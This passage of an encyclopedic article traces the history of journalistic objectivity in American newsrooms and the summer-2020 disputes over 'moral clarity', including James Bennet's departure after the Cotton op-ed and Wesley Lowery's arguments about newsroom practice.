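# The 2020 debate over moral clarity and objectivity in American newsrooms

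## What objectivity meant in American news before 2020

The 2020 debate over moral clarity was an argument among American journalists about how to report on racism and abuses of power. It began that summer, during the protests after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man. One camp held that "objectivity", the standard by which most large newsrooms had judged their work for about a century, had kept reporters from stating plainly what the evidence showed. They asked for "moral clarity" instead. Their opponents took this as a demand that reporters take sides. Some editors lost their jobs, and some newspapers changed their style guides. Much of the disagreement arose because people used the word "objectivity" to mean different things.

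McBride (2023), who teaches ethics to journalists at the Poynter Institute, asked three experienced colleagues what the fight was about. One of them, Tom Rosenstiel, a former newspaper press critic who co-wrote a popular textbook, answered that "objectivity" has three meanings. In the dictionary sense, an objective person has no point of view and brings nothing of their own to the subject, which nobody manages. In the academic sense, objectivity is a method. Everyone has prejudices, so an investigator adopts procedures that can correct for them. Journalists then developed a third sense, neutral presentation, in which reporters sound impartial, never write "I", and rely on style to create the impression of objectivity.

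Objective methods and neutral presentation don't always go together. A reporter can write in an even tone without checking anything. Fierce views about the police need not stop a reporter from looking for the witness who might prove her wrong and publishing an account that survives every challenge. Rosenstiel thinks the two camps agree on what good journalism is and differ mostly over terminology. That probably understates the disagreement, since newsrooms have dismissed people over it.

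### The business case for sounding impartial

For most of the nineteenth century, a typical American newspaper had ties to a political party. Jagannathan and Ence Morse (2026) point out in *News Journalism and the Principles of Objectivity* that such papers drew no firm line between reporting events and commenting on them. Some advertised their loyalty in their names, like the *Plattsburgh Republican*. Readers knew a paper's slant, and Fuller suspects in *News Values* that most of them chose a paper for it.

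Money was one reason for the change. From the 1830s the penny papers sold to a mass readership and lived on advertising, as *The New Republic* recounts in a review of *The View From Somewhere*, a book against objectivity by the radio journalist Lewis Raven Wallace. Publishers who wanted to sell to every household in a city had good reason not to insult half of them. The Associated Press, a news agency that dates from 1846, had an even stronger reason to avoid taking sides, because it supplied the same dispatches to papers of opposite parties. It sent out bare facts and let each paper add its own slant. Adolph Ochs, who bought the *New York Times* in 1896, promised to "give the news impartially, without fear or favor". By 1911 the journalism professor Charles Ross was telling students that "business reasons demand fairness", since no paper could afford to offend a large group of readers.

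The Ross quotation comes from *A Test of the News* (2023), an essay in the *Columbia Journalism Review* by Wesley Lowery, the reporter who did the most to popularize the phrase "moral clarity" in 2020. He uses the quotation to show that commerce shaped the profession's standards as much as principle did. A commercial motive doesn't make impartiality a fraud, but it helps explain why editors worried so much about how a story sounded, since subscribers could judge an article's tone without knowing how many phone calls the reporter had made.

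### A method for people with biases

The idea of objectivity as a method has a different origin, in a 1920 critique of the *New York Times*. That August *The New Republic* published *A Test of the News* (Lippmann and Merz, 1920), a 42-page supplement by two of its editors, Charles Merz and Walter Lippmann, who had worked on propaganda for the US Army during the First World War. They examined the *Times*'s coverage of the Russian Revolution from March 1917 to March 1920, across more than a thousand issues, and chose the paper for its reputation for accuracy. They found that it had reported events and atrocities that never happened. It had also told readers at least ninety-one times that the Bolshevik regime was near collapse, though the regime was still in power when the study ended.

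Lippmann and Merz's explanation mattered more than their count. They mostly blamed "hope and fear in the minds of reporters and editors". The journalists wanted to win the war and keep Bolshevism out, so they believed what the State Department, the old Russian embassy in Washington and supporters of the fallen regime told them. One May 1918 headline that Lippmann and Merz cited is in Harvard's online collection *New York Times Headlines*. Months after the Bolsheviks had taken over, it still used "Russia" to mean the Tsar's Russia and called the Bolsheviks the "foe".

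The ninety-one bad reports all matched what the editors hoped for, which is hard to put down to chance. Correspondents with poor access and worse sources could have made honest mistakes, so the number alone doesn't prove a motive, but honest mistakes should have fallen in both directions.

In *Liberty and the News*, a short book of the same year, Lippmann described the news columns as "common carriers", the legal term for businesses, such as railways, that must serve all customers on equal terms. He argued that democracy becomes unworkable when the people who control those columns decide by their own consciences what to report and for what purpose. To remedy this, according to The Nation's *Lippmann and the News*, he wanted journalism schools to train reporters in "the ideal of objective testimony", and he hoped that independent research bodies, which he called political observatories, would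 supply facts that newsrooms could not establish.

The method's early advocates wanted it because they were sure that journalists were biased. Rosenstiel (2020) puts this at the centre of his history in *Objectivity is Not Neutrality*, a lecture he gave in the middle of that summer's dispute. Greenberg and Lowery, who disagree about nearly everything else, also emphasise it. *The War on Objectivity in American Journalism* (Greenberg, 2022), a historian's long attack on the moral-clarity camp, presents Lippmann's objectivity as a safeguard against the reporter's subjectivity. Lowery reads Lippmann as asking for procedures to make up for the failures of what newspapers then called objectivity, and complains that today's editors quote Lippmann without noticing that he was criticising people like them.

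Rosenstiel also denies that the idea came from marketers. He is right about the method but not about neutral presentation, since the AP's bare dispatches, Ochs's promise and Ross's textbook all came before 1920.

Newsrooms adopted both at once, and the two became hard to tell apart. Greenberg's list of standard practices includes checking claims independently, talking to a mix of sources and attributing assertions so that readers can judge them, as well as a tone without anger, sarcasm or exaggeration. Jagannathan and Ence Morse, who criticize the norm, reduce it to three principles: give the facts without interpretation, favour no side in a political debate, and avoid language likely to stir emotion. In their example, a reporter covering a government employment report follows the norm if she gives the figures and quotes some reactions, but not if she calls the figures a "disaster" in her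 own voice.

Applying those principles would have done little to catch the *Times*'s error about Russia, because a calm dispatch that attributes a forecast of Bolshevik collapse to officials in Washington comes close to satisfying all of them.

Some employers expected their reporters, as well as their articles, to be neutral. In 1935 the Associated Press fired a reporter, Morris Watson, saying his work was not objective. The National Labor Relations Board and then the Supreme Court found that the AP had actually fired him to stop him from organising a union. Lowery treats the case as the start of a long habit of punishing reporters for what they say outside their work.

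### False balance and the attacks on the norm

In the early 1950s, Senator Joseph McCarthy exposed the weak point of neutral presentation. When he accused someone of being a Communist, reporters who followed the rules accurately reported the accusation but did not address whether it was true. Jagannathan and Ence Morse cite the historian David Oshinsky, who described reporters as a "conveyor belt" for McCarthy's material, including charges they knew to be false. Eric Sevareid of CBS complained that the "rigid formulae of so-called objectivity" had given lies the same prominence as the truth.

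Critics now use the term "false balance" for giving two sides equal weight when the evidence favours one. Climate coverage became a stock example. Greenberg writes that too many stories during George W. Bush's presidency gave a fringe of doubters roughly the same weight as the great majority of scientists. He regards this as a corruption of objectivity. He is right if objectivity is understood as a method, because a reporter falls into false balance by failing to find out which side the evidence favours or by choosing not to tell the reader.

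The charge is easy to overuse, though. The *Times* columnist Paul Krugman joked that if Bush called the world flat, the headlines would report that opinions differed. Greenberg replies that economic policy is not like the shape of the earth, since people disagree about it over ideology and analysis as well as fact. The two sides of a public argument often can't agree on whether their dispute is purely factual.

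After McCarthy, some news organisations kept the norm of objectivity but pushed for more verification. In the 1960s, critics from both ends of the political spectrum attacked the norm itself. Writers on the left argued that reporters deferred to officials and corporate owners, and that their neutral pose helped preserve the status quo. Segregationist politicians said the correspondents who came to cover civil rights were hostile to the South. Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice president, complained of "a small and unelected elite" in the newsrooms. The two camps disagreed about which way the press leaned, but both believed its neutral tone hid a point of view.

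Black readers had a more specific complaint, that the press portrayed them falsely. Lowery recalls that the Kerner Commission, which the government set up to investigate the riots of 1967, reported that Black residents resented this and distrusted the press. Rosenstiel calls the underlying problem "default culture", in which the assumptions of a mostly white, male and older staff are mistaken for neutrality. It shows more clearly in the choice of stories than in their tone, and careful wording cannot make up for a story that nobody assigned. According to The New Republic's review, the *New York Times* ran five stories on AIDS in 1982, none of them on the front page, as the death toll rose to around 400. The same year it ran fifty on a Tylenol scare that killed seven people.

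Greenberg answers that opinion writers, who never claimed neutrality, neglected the same groups, and that coverage improved because society changed. This is a fair defence against the charge that objectivity caused the neglect, but it also makes it harder to present objectivity as the cure, since newsrooms that aimed for it still neglected these groups for decades.

Editors responded by loosening the rules. They set up investigative teams, let veteran reporters write "news analysis", and made room for more personal writing. Many journalists stopped using the word "objectivity". In 1996 the Society of Professional Journalists, a national association, removed from its ethics code a line calling for "objectivity in reporting the news" and told members to "distinguish between advocacy and news reporting". In 2020, objectivity's defenders were arguing for a term the society had dropped, though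 most newsrooms still followed the habits behind it.

### The view from nowhere

The phrase "the view from nowhere", a source of confusion in the later debate, is the title of the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1986 book, a qualified defence of objectivity. In *The View from Nowhere*, a person starts with their own view, then steps back and forms a wider conception that includes that view and other people's, and explains why the world looks to each of them as it does. Nagel warned against thinking the wider conception can replace the personal views it grew from, and equally against giving up on it because nobody reaches it completely.

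Rosenstiel gives the example of his friend Paul Taylor, a reporter who used to write down what he thought a story would be before he went out to report it. Afterwards he checked the note. If he had got no further than his first guess, he had not done enough reporting or had not really listened.

Jay Rosen, a journalism professor and blogger, took Nagel's phrase "the view from nowhere" and used it for nearly the opposite, a reporter's pretence of having no view. Rosen's usage caught on, and Wallace's title plays on it. Critics who attack "the view from nowhere" are therefore usually attacking that pretence, and many of them don't object to what Nagel described. Rosen is one of them, and Greenberg quotes him as writing that if objectivity means pulling back the camera to show one's own position as one of many, "I second the motion".

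### The Trump years, and the wall between news and opinion

Donald Trump's 2016 campaign strained these norms. Jim Rutenberg, then a media columnist at the *New York Times*, asked how a reporter who believed Trump was a dangerous demagogue should cover him, and concluded that the reporter would have to throw out the profession's textbook. Rosen wrote that the normal rules did not apply. Steve Adler, the editor-in-chief of Reuters, told his staff that they did, and that the methods Reuters used to cover Iran and China would work in Washington too. Marty Baron, the editor of the *Washington Post*, said of the press and the administration, "We're not at war, we're at work."

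The argument soon centered on individual words. In January 2017 an NPR executive, Michael Oreskes, defended the network's decision not to call Trump's false statements "lies", a word that implies an intent to deceive. The same day, the public radio show *Marketplace* fired Wallace, who had written a blog post questioning objectivity. By 2019 newsrooms were arguing over whether to call Trump's tweets racist.

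Greenberg believes that reporters largely abandoned the norm in these years, and he cites studies by the Pew Research Center and Harvard's Shorenstein Center that found coverage of Trump unusually negative. But if, as Greenberg himself says, even the blandest description of Trump's conduct amounted to an indictment, reporters who strictly followed the norm would also have produced negative coverage. Studies by RAND, a research institute, are more relevant evidence because they analysed the language of news reports. Their lead author concluded that American journalism had become more subjective.

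Large newspapers also kept a formal division between news and opinion, which is necessary background for the events of 2020. Reporters in the news department are not supposed to argue for a policy or a candidate. The opinion department publishes unsigned editorials, which give the paper's own position, along with signed columns and op-eds. An op-ed is typically an article by an outside contributor, and editors may run one because the paper disagrees with it. At the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, each department had its own head, who answered to the publisher, so the editor in charge of the news had no say over what the op-ed page ran. The division was never complete, since critics and some columnists work in the news department and still give their opinions.

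Social media further blurred the line between news and opinion. Links to op-eds and news reports looked much the same in a feed, and reporters who kept their views out of their articles often put them on Twitter. Many employers treated those posts as part of the job. The Associated Press barred its staff from expressing political opinions in any public forum. A reporter who tweeted that the president should be removed risked a reprimand or worse, even if a columnist at the same newspaper could say so in print.

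## The newsroom protests and departures of summer 2020

Wesley Lowery came into conflict with those social media rules in 2019, the year before the protests. He was then a national correspondent at the *Washington Post*, on a team that had won a Pulitzer Prize for covering police shootings. When the *New York Times* ran a retrospective on the Tea Party, a conservative movement of the early 2010s, Lowery complained on Twitter that the article ignored race. He called the movement a "hysterical grassroots tantrum" over having a Black president. The *Times* later added the racial context to the article.

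Marty Baron, the *Post*'s editor, and his managing editor, Tracy Grant, told Lowery that the tweets broke the paper's rules and threatened its credibility. The Daily Beast, citing people inside the *Post*, reported that Baron suggested Lowery become an opinion writer or work for an advocacy organisation. Baron also threatened to fire him if he broke the rules again. Early in 2020 Lowery, the best-known advocate of moral clarity, announced that he was leaving for CBS News. He left the *Post* months before George Floyd's death.

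Ben Smith, the media columnist of the *Times*, obtained the internal memos and published them that June. The Washington Examiner's *Marty Baron seems like a pretty good boss* (2020), a column defending Baron, lists three complaints from the memos. They said Lowery had made overtly political comments, attacked a competitor and criticised his own colleagues in public. The first two complaints concern whether a reporter appears neutral, while the third falls under an ordinary workplace rule that an editor could also enforce at a partisan magazine. The *Times*'s change to its Tea Party article suggests that Lowery had a point about it, but this didn't help him, because a rule about how reporters sound in public applies whether or not they are right.

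Like Lowery, the *Post* reporter Felicia Sonmez got in trouble with the paper. It put her on leave in January 2020 because, just after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died, she had tweeted an old article about a rape allegation against him. Hundreds of colleagues signed a letter protesting the decision, and the paper backed down, conceding that she had broken no rule. A committee of reporters then surveyed more than fifty of the *Post*'s staff about the social media policy. Nieman Lab, in *"Women and people of color [are] more susceptible to discipline"* (2020), published excerpts from the committee's report, which Smith had leaked on Twitter. Many reporters believed that white men got away with posts that would get their female and minority colleagues in trouble. The committee collected complaints but did not count disciplinary cases, so its report is good evidence that staff were resentful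 but weaker evidence that editors enforced the rules unequally.

One climate reporter told the committee that it was "a fact" that the world needs carbon pricing, but that tweeting this would be considered political. Whether carbon pricing reduces emissions is a factual question, but whether a country should adopt it also depends on a value judgment about who should bear the cost.

### "Send In the Troops"

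On June 3, 2020, nine days after Floyd's death, the opinion section of the *Times* published "Send In the Troops", an op-ed by Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas. Most of the protests were peaceful, but there had been rioting and looting in a number of cities. Cotton argued that the president could invoke the Insurrection Act, which allows the use of soldiers inside the country, to send the military to help local police. He wanted an "overwhelming show of force to disperse, detain and ultimately deter lawbreakers" (quoted in The Week's *New York Times publisher, editor defend publishing Tom Cotton op-ed*).

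Cotton distinguished rioters and looters from peaceful protesters. In a tweet preserved by the media news aggregator Mediagazer, he later accused the *Times* of smearing him by blurring the two. He wrote that he had proposed using troops only against riots, as a backup if the police were overwhelmed. Many of his critics skipped over the distinction between rioters and protesters. But soldiers would have found it hard to apply on the street, because Cotton also claimed that left-wing radicals were "infiltrating protest marches", and soldiers would have had to pick them out of the crowd.

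The *Times* had approached Senator Cotton with the idea of writing a piece. James Dao, the deputy who ran the op-ed page, oversaw its acceptance and review, and a junior editor, Adam Rubenstein, worked on it. Their boss, James Bennet, had run the opinion department since 2016 and was a leading candidate to become the paper's next executive editor. He did not read the op-ed before it went online.

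Within hours, dozens of *Times* employees tweeted the same sentence: "Running this puts Black @nytimes staff in danger." The NewsGuild of New York, the union that represents many of the paper's journalists, said the op-ed "pours gasoline on the fire", Salon (2020) reported. Some employees called in sick on Thursday, and more than 800 signed a letter of objection. News reporters joined in alongside opinion staff, which was a break with custom.

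The tweets raised a question of safety and did not mention objectivity. Some of the staff meant that soldiers might hurt Black journalists covering the protests if Trump sent them. The fear had some basis, since police had arrested Lowery while he was reporting on the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, over the police killing of a Black teenager. But that danger came from the policy, and a senator with influence at the White House could recommend it to the president without the *Times*. An activist who spoke to Smith made a broader claim, which the New Statesman repeated, that the article "felt violent" and was "a call to action that could hurt people". On that view, publishing the argument did harm whether or not anyone acted on it. It is hard to see how an op-ed page could apply this as a general rule, because supporters of any war or police crackdown call for actions that could hurt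 people.

Other critics attacked the op-ed's accuracy. Cotton had written that "cadres of left-wing radicals like antifa", a loose network of militant anti-fascists, were exploiting the marches, but nobody had substantiated this. He had also claimed that the police "bore the brunt" of the violence. The *Times* columnist Michelle Goldberg, who called the piece fascist, noted that Cotton cited George H. W. Bush's use of federal troops in the 1992 Los Angeles riots as a precedent without telling readers that California's governor had invited them. Cotton seemed to propose sending soldiers into states over their governors' objections. Tom Jones of Poynter set out these complaints alongside the case for publishing, and quoted Karen Attiah, an opinion editor at the *Washington Post*, who insisted that opinion writing still has to be fact-checked.

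The objection about factual errors was stronger than the one about danger, because it would apply equally to a factually careless op-ed by a Democrat. It was also an argument for better editing. An editor could have asked Cotton for evidence, cut the claims about antifa and explained what happened in 1992, and the *Times* would still have published a senator's call for troops. Most of the staff who tweeted would presumably have objected to that version too.

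### How Bennet lost his job

Bennet defended the decision on June 4, first on Twitter and then in an essay for the *Times*. He opposed Cotton's proposal himself, and the editorial board had already defended the protests, but he thought readers should see the counter-arguments, especially from people in a position to set policy. His main argument, included in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Head Of 'New York Times' Editorial Page Steps Down Amid Controversy* (2020), was that printing only views editors agreed with would damage the paper's independence. In a note to the staff that day, the publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, also defended running the piece.

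By Thursday evening the paper had changed its position. It announced that a "rushed editorial process" had led to the publication of a piece that did not meet its standards, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Bennet admitted that he hadn't read the piece, which badly weakened his defence that he owed readers a considered choice of opposing views. The same day Nick Summers, a well-regarded business editor, told colleagues in an online meeting that he would not work for Bennet, and others agreed in the chat.

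On Friday, June 5, Sulzberger and Bennet met the staff by video, along with Dean Baquet, the executive editor, who ran the news department. Sulzberger told them that the op-ed should never have run. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reported that Bennet apologised profusely for the hurt it had caused and admitted that the news cycle had "stampeded" his section. When someone asked about Bennet's leadership, Sulzberger praised him and said the job was tough.

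That day the paper also attached a long editors' note to the op-ed, which stayed online. The editors wrote that it "fell short of our standards and should not have been published". They listed the claims about antifa and the police, and admitted that senior editors had not been involved enough in a piece that needed the closest scrutiny. *New York Times editorial page editor resigns after op-ed controversy* (2020), a chronology from Georgetown University's Free Speech Project, gives the most detail on this part. The note mixed two conclusions, since a rushed edit is a reason to fix an article but doesn't show that it should never have appeared.

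Sulzberger announced Bennet's resignation on Sunday, June 7. In a memo quoted in CNN's *James Bennet resigns from New York Times after Cotton op-ed backlash* (2020), he blamed "a significant breakdown in our editing processes" and said it was not the first in recent years. The year before, the paper had apologised for an antisemitic cartoon in its international edition, and a court had allowed Sarah Palin, the former vice-presidential candidate, to sue over an editorial, edited by Bennet, that wrongly linked her to a 2011 shooting. Dao had publicly taken responsibility for the Cotton piece and asked people not to blame Rubenstein. Sulzberger took Dao off the masthead, the printed list of senior editors, and moved him to a newsroom job. Katie Kingsbury, another deputy, took over the section through the November election and told her staff to call or text her at once about anything in it that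 gave them "the slightest pause".

Bennet and Sulzberger have given different accounts of these events. Bennet published his in a long essay for *The Economist* in December 2023, and Fox News reported it along with the publisher's reply. Bennet recalled that when the criticism started, Sulzberger had already emailed him to say, "I get and support the reason for including the piece". According to Bennet, Sulzberger reasoned that the White House and most of the Senate shared Cotton's view. Sulzberger criticized only the packaging, and wanted links to op-eds that took the other side. Baquet, too, thought readers should know what an influential senator might be telling the president. Then, on the Saturday morning, Sulzberger phoned Bennet "with an icy anger" and demanded his resignation. Bennet said Sulzberger would have to fire him, but later called back and agreed to resign.

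Sulzberger replied that Bennet had constructed a "false narrative" about the *Times*. He said that he and Bennet had always shared the same principles but disagreed about how to carry them out, adding, "Execution matters. Leadership matters." In the remarks Fox News quoted, he did not dispute the email.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. A publisher can think it right to run an op-ed by Cotton and then, on discovering that his opinion editor never read it, decide that somebody else should run the department. The accounts differ on whether the bad editing or the staff's anger cost Bennet his job, and the timing supports Bennet's account. Sulzberger knew about the rushed editing by Thursday evening but still defended Bennet on Friday, and he demanded the resignation only after the meeting had gone badly. He told the Daily Beast at the time, as reported in Fox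 News' *New York Times editor resigns amid staff fury over Sen. Cotton op-ed*, that an editor in a crisis has to be able to "show up on Monday morning and lead the team out of it". He had concluded that Bennet could not. Someone quoted in *Vanity Fair* that week made the same point more bluntly, saying that a person in such a political job is "dead" without support.

Bennet was not simply the victim of a mob, and Kennedy (2022) rejects that description in *No, James Bennet was not a victim of the woke mob*. Bennet had made earlier mistakes, and an editor who defends an article he hasn't read gives his staff a reason to doubt him that has nothing to do with their politics. Jay Rosen offered another explanation in PressThink's *Battleship Newspaper* (2020). He thought Bennet had failed because he would not face the possibility that nobody could defend the Trump administration without bigotry,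 demagoguery or invention, in which case the usual search for a respectable opposing view would not work. But that explanation is an odd fit for the Cotton case, since an editor could check whether California's governor had invited the troops in 1992 without judging the administration as a whole.

Accounts differ on what Bennet apologised for. The *Times* reported that he had told the Friday meeting the op-ed should not have run. Bennet told Smith in 2022 that he had never apologised for publishing it. He later wrote that he had said only that he was sorry for the pain his leadership had caused, which is closer to CJR's version. He did approve the editors' note, according to Poynter, and he now calls that his one regret.

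### Philadelphia and Pittsburgh

The *Philadelphia Inquirer* had its own crisis the same week. On Tuesday, June 2, it printed a column by its architecture critic, Inga Saffron, about the damage rioters had done to buildings. She argued that such damage falls hardest on the people the protesters wanted to help. An editor gave the column the headline "Buildings Matter, Too", a play on "Black Lives Matter" that seemed to value property as highly as a man's life. Stan Wischnowski, the executive editor, had approved the headline, according to the Free Speech Project. He co-signed an apology the next day, and on Thursday about forty employees called in "sick and tired". Wischnowski resigned that weekend after twenty years at the paper.

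Few people at the *Inquirer* thought the headline alone had led to his departure. Staff members told Jones that they generally liked him and respected his work, but that management had long ignored their complaints about unequal pay and the shortage of journalists of colour. On a staff video call about race, scheduled before the headline appeared, several journalists pointed out that the *Inquirer* could find only one Black male reporter to cover the protests, in a city where most residents are not white. The publisher, Lisa Hughes, responded with a plan to diversify the newsroom. The staff's complaints were close to the one about "default culture" that Black readers and reporters had been making for decades. They had little to do with neutrality, and a rule letting reporters speak more plainly about racism would not have made the staff more diverse.

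Managers at the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* took Alexis Johnson, a Black reporter, off coverage of the protests after she tweeted pictures of a parking lot strewn with rubbish. It looked like the aftermath of a riot, but fans had left the mess at a past concert by the country singer Kenny Chesney. Her joke was that nobody had called the police then or lectured country music fans about their behaviour.

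The executive editor, Keith Burris, believed the tweet revealed a bias, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Racial protests prompt waves of upheaval in America's newsrooms*. When much of the newsroom sided with Johnson, managers barred those colleagues from the story as well. Michael Santiago, a Black photographer, said he had also lost his protest assignments. Editors took down two protest stories and rewrote them. Jones, who agreed with Baquet that the *Times* must not become an opposition party, called the treatment of Johnson "appalling and shameful".

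This was the most direct use of the objectivity rule that summer, and the case for it was weak. Johnson hadn't endorsed the protests or criticised the police. At most, she had implied that people judge crowds unequally. An editor who worried that this view might distort her reporting could have read her copy more closely, or asked her to interview shop owners as well as marchers. Barring her made the paper look impartial to some readers but biased to others, and the larger ban that followed left it with fewer reporters to cover the biggest story in the city. Johnson told *Pittsburgh City Paper* that Black journalists had been covering such events "accurately and fairly" for generations.

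### Columnists, magazines and the *Wall Street Journal*

Lee Fang, a reporter at The Intercept, a left-leaning online publication, had to apologise after colleagues objected to a video interview he had posted. In it, a Black man wondered why Black lives seemed to count only when the killer was white. Fang kept his job, and The Christian Science Monitor included the episode in its list of newsroom revolts. Recording what people at a protest think is ordinary reporting, but reporters choose which interviews to post, and Fang's critics evidently took his choice as a sign of his own view.

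Bari Weiss, an opinion editor and columnist at the *Times*, had written on Twitter that the fight over the Cotton piece was a civil war between the paper's young "woke" staff and its older liberals. Several colleagues publicly disputed this. When someone asked at Friday's meeting whether the *Times* would fire her, managers said no, but that they were looking at her conduct on social media. She resigned on July 14 with an open letter to Sulzberger in which she accused colleagues of bullying her. That week Andrew Sullivan also announced that he was leaving *New York* magazine, where he wrote a weekly column. He told his readers that a critical mass of its staff and managers no longer wanted to associate with him. Both were opinion writers, so neutrality rules had never applied to them. They complained that publications had become too narrow in the opinions they would tolerate.

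Adam Rapoport, editor of the food magazine *Bon Appétit*, and Christine Barberich, editor of Refinery29, a website for young women, stepped down because of how they had treated their staff. Hobbs (2020), in *Study Hall Digest 6/15/2020*, blamed toxic workplaces where managers had ignored employees of colour for years. In his parting statement, Rapoport conceded that his failings had harmed the magazine's staff and readers. Neither departure had anything to do with how journalists cover the news, though people often listed both with that summer's other departures as proof of a purge over ideas or as the overdue end of "both sides" journalism.

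The *Wall Street Journal*'s leaders responded differently to similar pressure. On June 16 the paper ran an op-ed by Vice President Mike Pence, who claimed that the press was frightening the public about a second wave of Covid-19. Jones compared it with Cotton's piece and wrote that both had needed much closer editing. In July more than 280 of the *Journal*'s reporters and editors sent the publisher a letter criticising the opinion section. The editorial board answered, "We are not The New York Times," according to *7 Woke Rebellions in America's Newsrooms* (Lucas, 2020), written for a conservative website. The paper's opinion editor stayed. Staff at the two newspapers made overlapping complaints about accuracy, so the outcomes probably differed more because of the people in charge than because of the quality of the op-eds.

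### Ben Smith's explanation

Smith's column, "Inside the Revolts Erupting in America's Big Newsrooms", appeared on June 7, the day Bennet resigned. He traced the conflict to Ferguson, where Lowery and several other young reporters, many of them Black, had watched the police at close range in 2014. One journalist told Smith about walking in circles to obey a police order that turned out to be unconstitutional, an experience that made the reporter question everything, "including the rules of our reporting". By 2020 some of those reporters were well known, and Lowery was calling on Twitter for journalists to rebuild their industry around moral clarity.

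Smith saw two groups trying to work in the same newsrooms. One wanted to persuade the widest possible audience that its reporting was neutral. The other believed that fair coverage of race or Trump required clear moral judgments. He expected the second group to win, partly for commercial reasons. Publishers had once depended on advertisers who disliked controversy, but now increasingly depended on passionate readers who paid for subscriptions. This shift reversed the old business case for sounding impartial. It also gives some support to critics who suspected that publishers were giving in to their customers, although Smith inferred that motive from the business model and did not report anyone admitting to it.

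His explanation fits some of that summer's cases much better than others. Lowery and Johnson were both news reporters. Baron reprimanded Lowery mostly for sounding partial in public, and Burris removed Johnson for the same reason. Bennet lost his post over an opinion piece, in a dispute about which opinions to publish and how carefully to check them. Wischnowski left mainly over hiring and pay, and Rapoport and Barberich over how they ran their workplaces. None of these editors lost a job over false balance in a news story, which has been the standard complaint about objectivity since McCarthy.

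The protests pushed executives to say what they thought the rules were. Sulzberger told Smith not to read Bennet's departure as a philosophical shift. According to Commonweal, he said that the *Times* was not retreating from "the principles of independence and objectivity", but added, "We don't pretend to be objective about things like human rights and racism." He was presumably using "objective" to mean neutral between racists and their opponents, since he can't have meant that the paper would stop checking facts about racism. Few of his critics wanted that kind of neutrality either, but they wanted to know whether the exception also covered disputed questions, such as how to police a riot.

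Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of the news website Axios, went further than Sulzberger. Poynter reported that he told his reporters they could join the protests and that the company would pay their bail if the police arrested them. Most news organisations still forbade their staff to march, for fear that readers would call them biased.

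## The case for moral clarity

In "A Reckoning Over Objectivity, Led by Black Journalists", a *New York Times* op-ed published on June 23, 2020, Lowery gave his reasons for wanting moral clarity. He complains that critics have relied instead on a single sentence from his tweets. The op-ed is the better guide to his views because it contains an argument. Lowery quotes it at length in Mosaic Theory's *On journalistic "objectivity"*, a 2026 essay in which he denies that he ever wanted to replace objectivity.

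### The choices behind a neutral story

Lowery's argument starts with the decisions journalists make before they write anything. An editor chooses which events to cover and how many reporters to send. The reporter then chooses whom to call, which facts to put near the top and which to leave out. Lowery called this a "pyramid of subjective decision-making", a phrase quoted by the media writer Mathew Ingram in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Objectivity isn’t a magic wand* (2020).

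Hardly anyone disputes that journalists make these choices, but the word "subjective" can mislead. Doctors also make choices that rules don't settle, such as which test to order, yet some diagnose better than others. Lowery's argument only requires "subjective" to mean that the choices take judgment. If it meant that no choice was better than any other, he couldn't complain that editors had chosen badly.

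He complains that nearly all the people making these choices have been white and have had a white reader in mind. When editors discuss whether a sentence is objective, he wrote, they are usually guessing how it will look to a theoretical reader "who is invariably assumed to be white". A belief common among the paper's Black readers but not shared by this theoretical reader sounds like opinion, so an editor cuts it or attributes it to an activist.

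In *A Conversation About Being Black in the Newsroom*, a Slate interview that July (Craven, 2020), Lowery said that when he voiced a belief that was entirely mainstream among Black Americans, white colleagues would think it was crazy. He thought segregation was part of the reason. Black Americans have more white friends than white Americans have Black friends, so white Americans do most of the misunderstanding.

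Lowery's claim about an imagined white reader later got some support from an audit of the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. The paper commissioned Temple University to audit its staff and coverage after the "Buildings Matter, Too" headline. *Beyond Objectivity*, a 2023 report by the former news executives Downie and Heyward, quotes the auditors' finding that the paper's sourcing and editing habits "favored an imagined print reader who was older, whiter, wealthier, and more suburban". This is so close to Lowery's wording that the auditors may have had his op-ed in mind when they wrote it, eight months after it came out. Still, they had examined more than 3,000 of the paper's stories, while he had argued from experience.

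Editors need not have been prejudiced to write for well-off suburban households. If advertisers most wanted to reach these households, the old commercial reasons for not giving offence would have led even an editor with no racial views to write for them.

Objectivity as a method relies on procedures meant to catch this kind of bias. Ingram argued that the scientific method, the model for those procedures, didn't stop eminent researchers from "proving" that women were inferior to men and Black people less intelligent than white people. People who share an assumption tend not to test it, so a rule that reporters must check doubtful claims won't help if nobody in the newsroom doubts the claim.

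### Why a euphemism might be a moral failing

Lowery argues that the news this process produces misinforms people. In the op-ed, he gives two examples from his years covering police violence. Newsrooms write "officer-involved shooting", a phrase from police press offices, when they mean that the police shot someone. They also rush out stories based entirely on a police statement, without trying to get the account of the person who was shot.

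Both practices fall short of journalism's ordinary standards. Calling the other party is a basic part of reporting, and a phrase that hides who fired the gun leaves out the most important fact. Dean Baquet, the *Times*'s former executive editor, understood Lowery to be saying that newspapers were not living up to their own definition of objectivity. The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s editor has since told Downie and Heyward that his newsroom had discussed a policy on checking what the police say before reporting it.

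In 2026 Lowery compared plain reporting to describing the weather. It was raining in Washington as he wrote, and he saw no reason why a reader should come away neutral about whether the ground outside his home was wet. The comparison works well for the police shooting but less well for racism. Everyone agrees on what counts as rain, but two people can agree on every word a politician said and still disagree about whether it was racist.

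Lowery also calls these habits immoral because they protect people who have done harm. In the op-ed, he wrote that deferring to precedent is a poor excuse for decisions that might "let powerful bad actors off the hook". In Mosaic Theory he directs the charge at euphemism that journalists use "knowingly", which limits it considerably. An editor who honestly finds the evidence mixed, and picks a mild word for that reason, may be wrong without having done anything immoral. Many of the editors Lowery was criticising would probably have described themselves this way.

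In the op-ed, Lowery also proposed that journalists pledge to devote themselves to accuracy, seek out the views of people they were inclined to disagree with, and put equally hard questions to people they agreed with, which an activist would find difficult. On this account, moral clarity is close to objectivity as a method, with an added duty to publish the results in unambiguous language. Steven Waldman, who runs Report for America, which places young reporters in local newsrooms, told Downie and Heyward that he saw moral clarity as a motive for reporting, not as something that should determine what a reporter writes. Lowery's op-ed is mostly consistent with that view.

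The phrase "moral clarity" itself suggests certainty about who is right. The day after James Bennet resigned, CJR's newsletter called for a journalism in which "moral clarity and life experience are central, not shunned", and did not mention a pledge to question one's own side. Readers who met the idea there could reasonably have understood it as a call for that certainty.

### What Lowery would have newsrooms do

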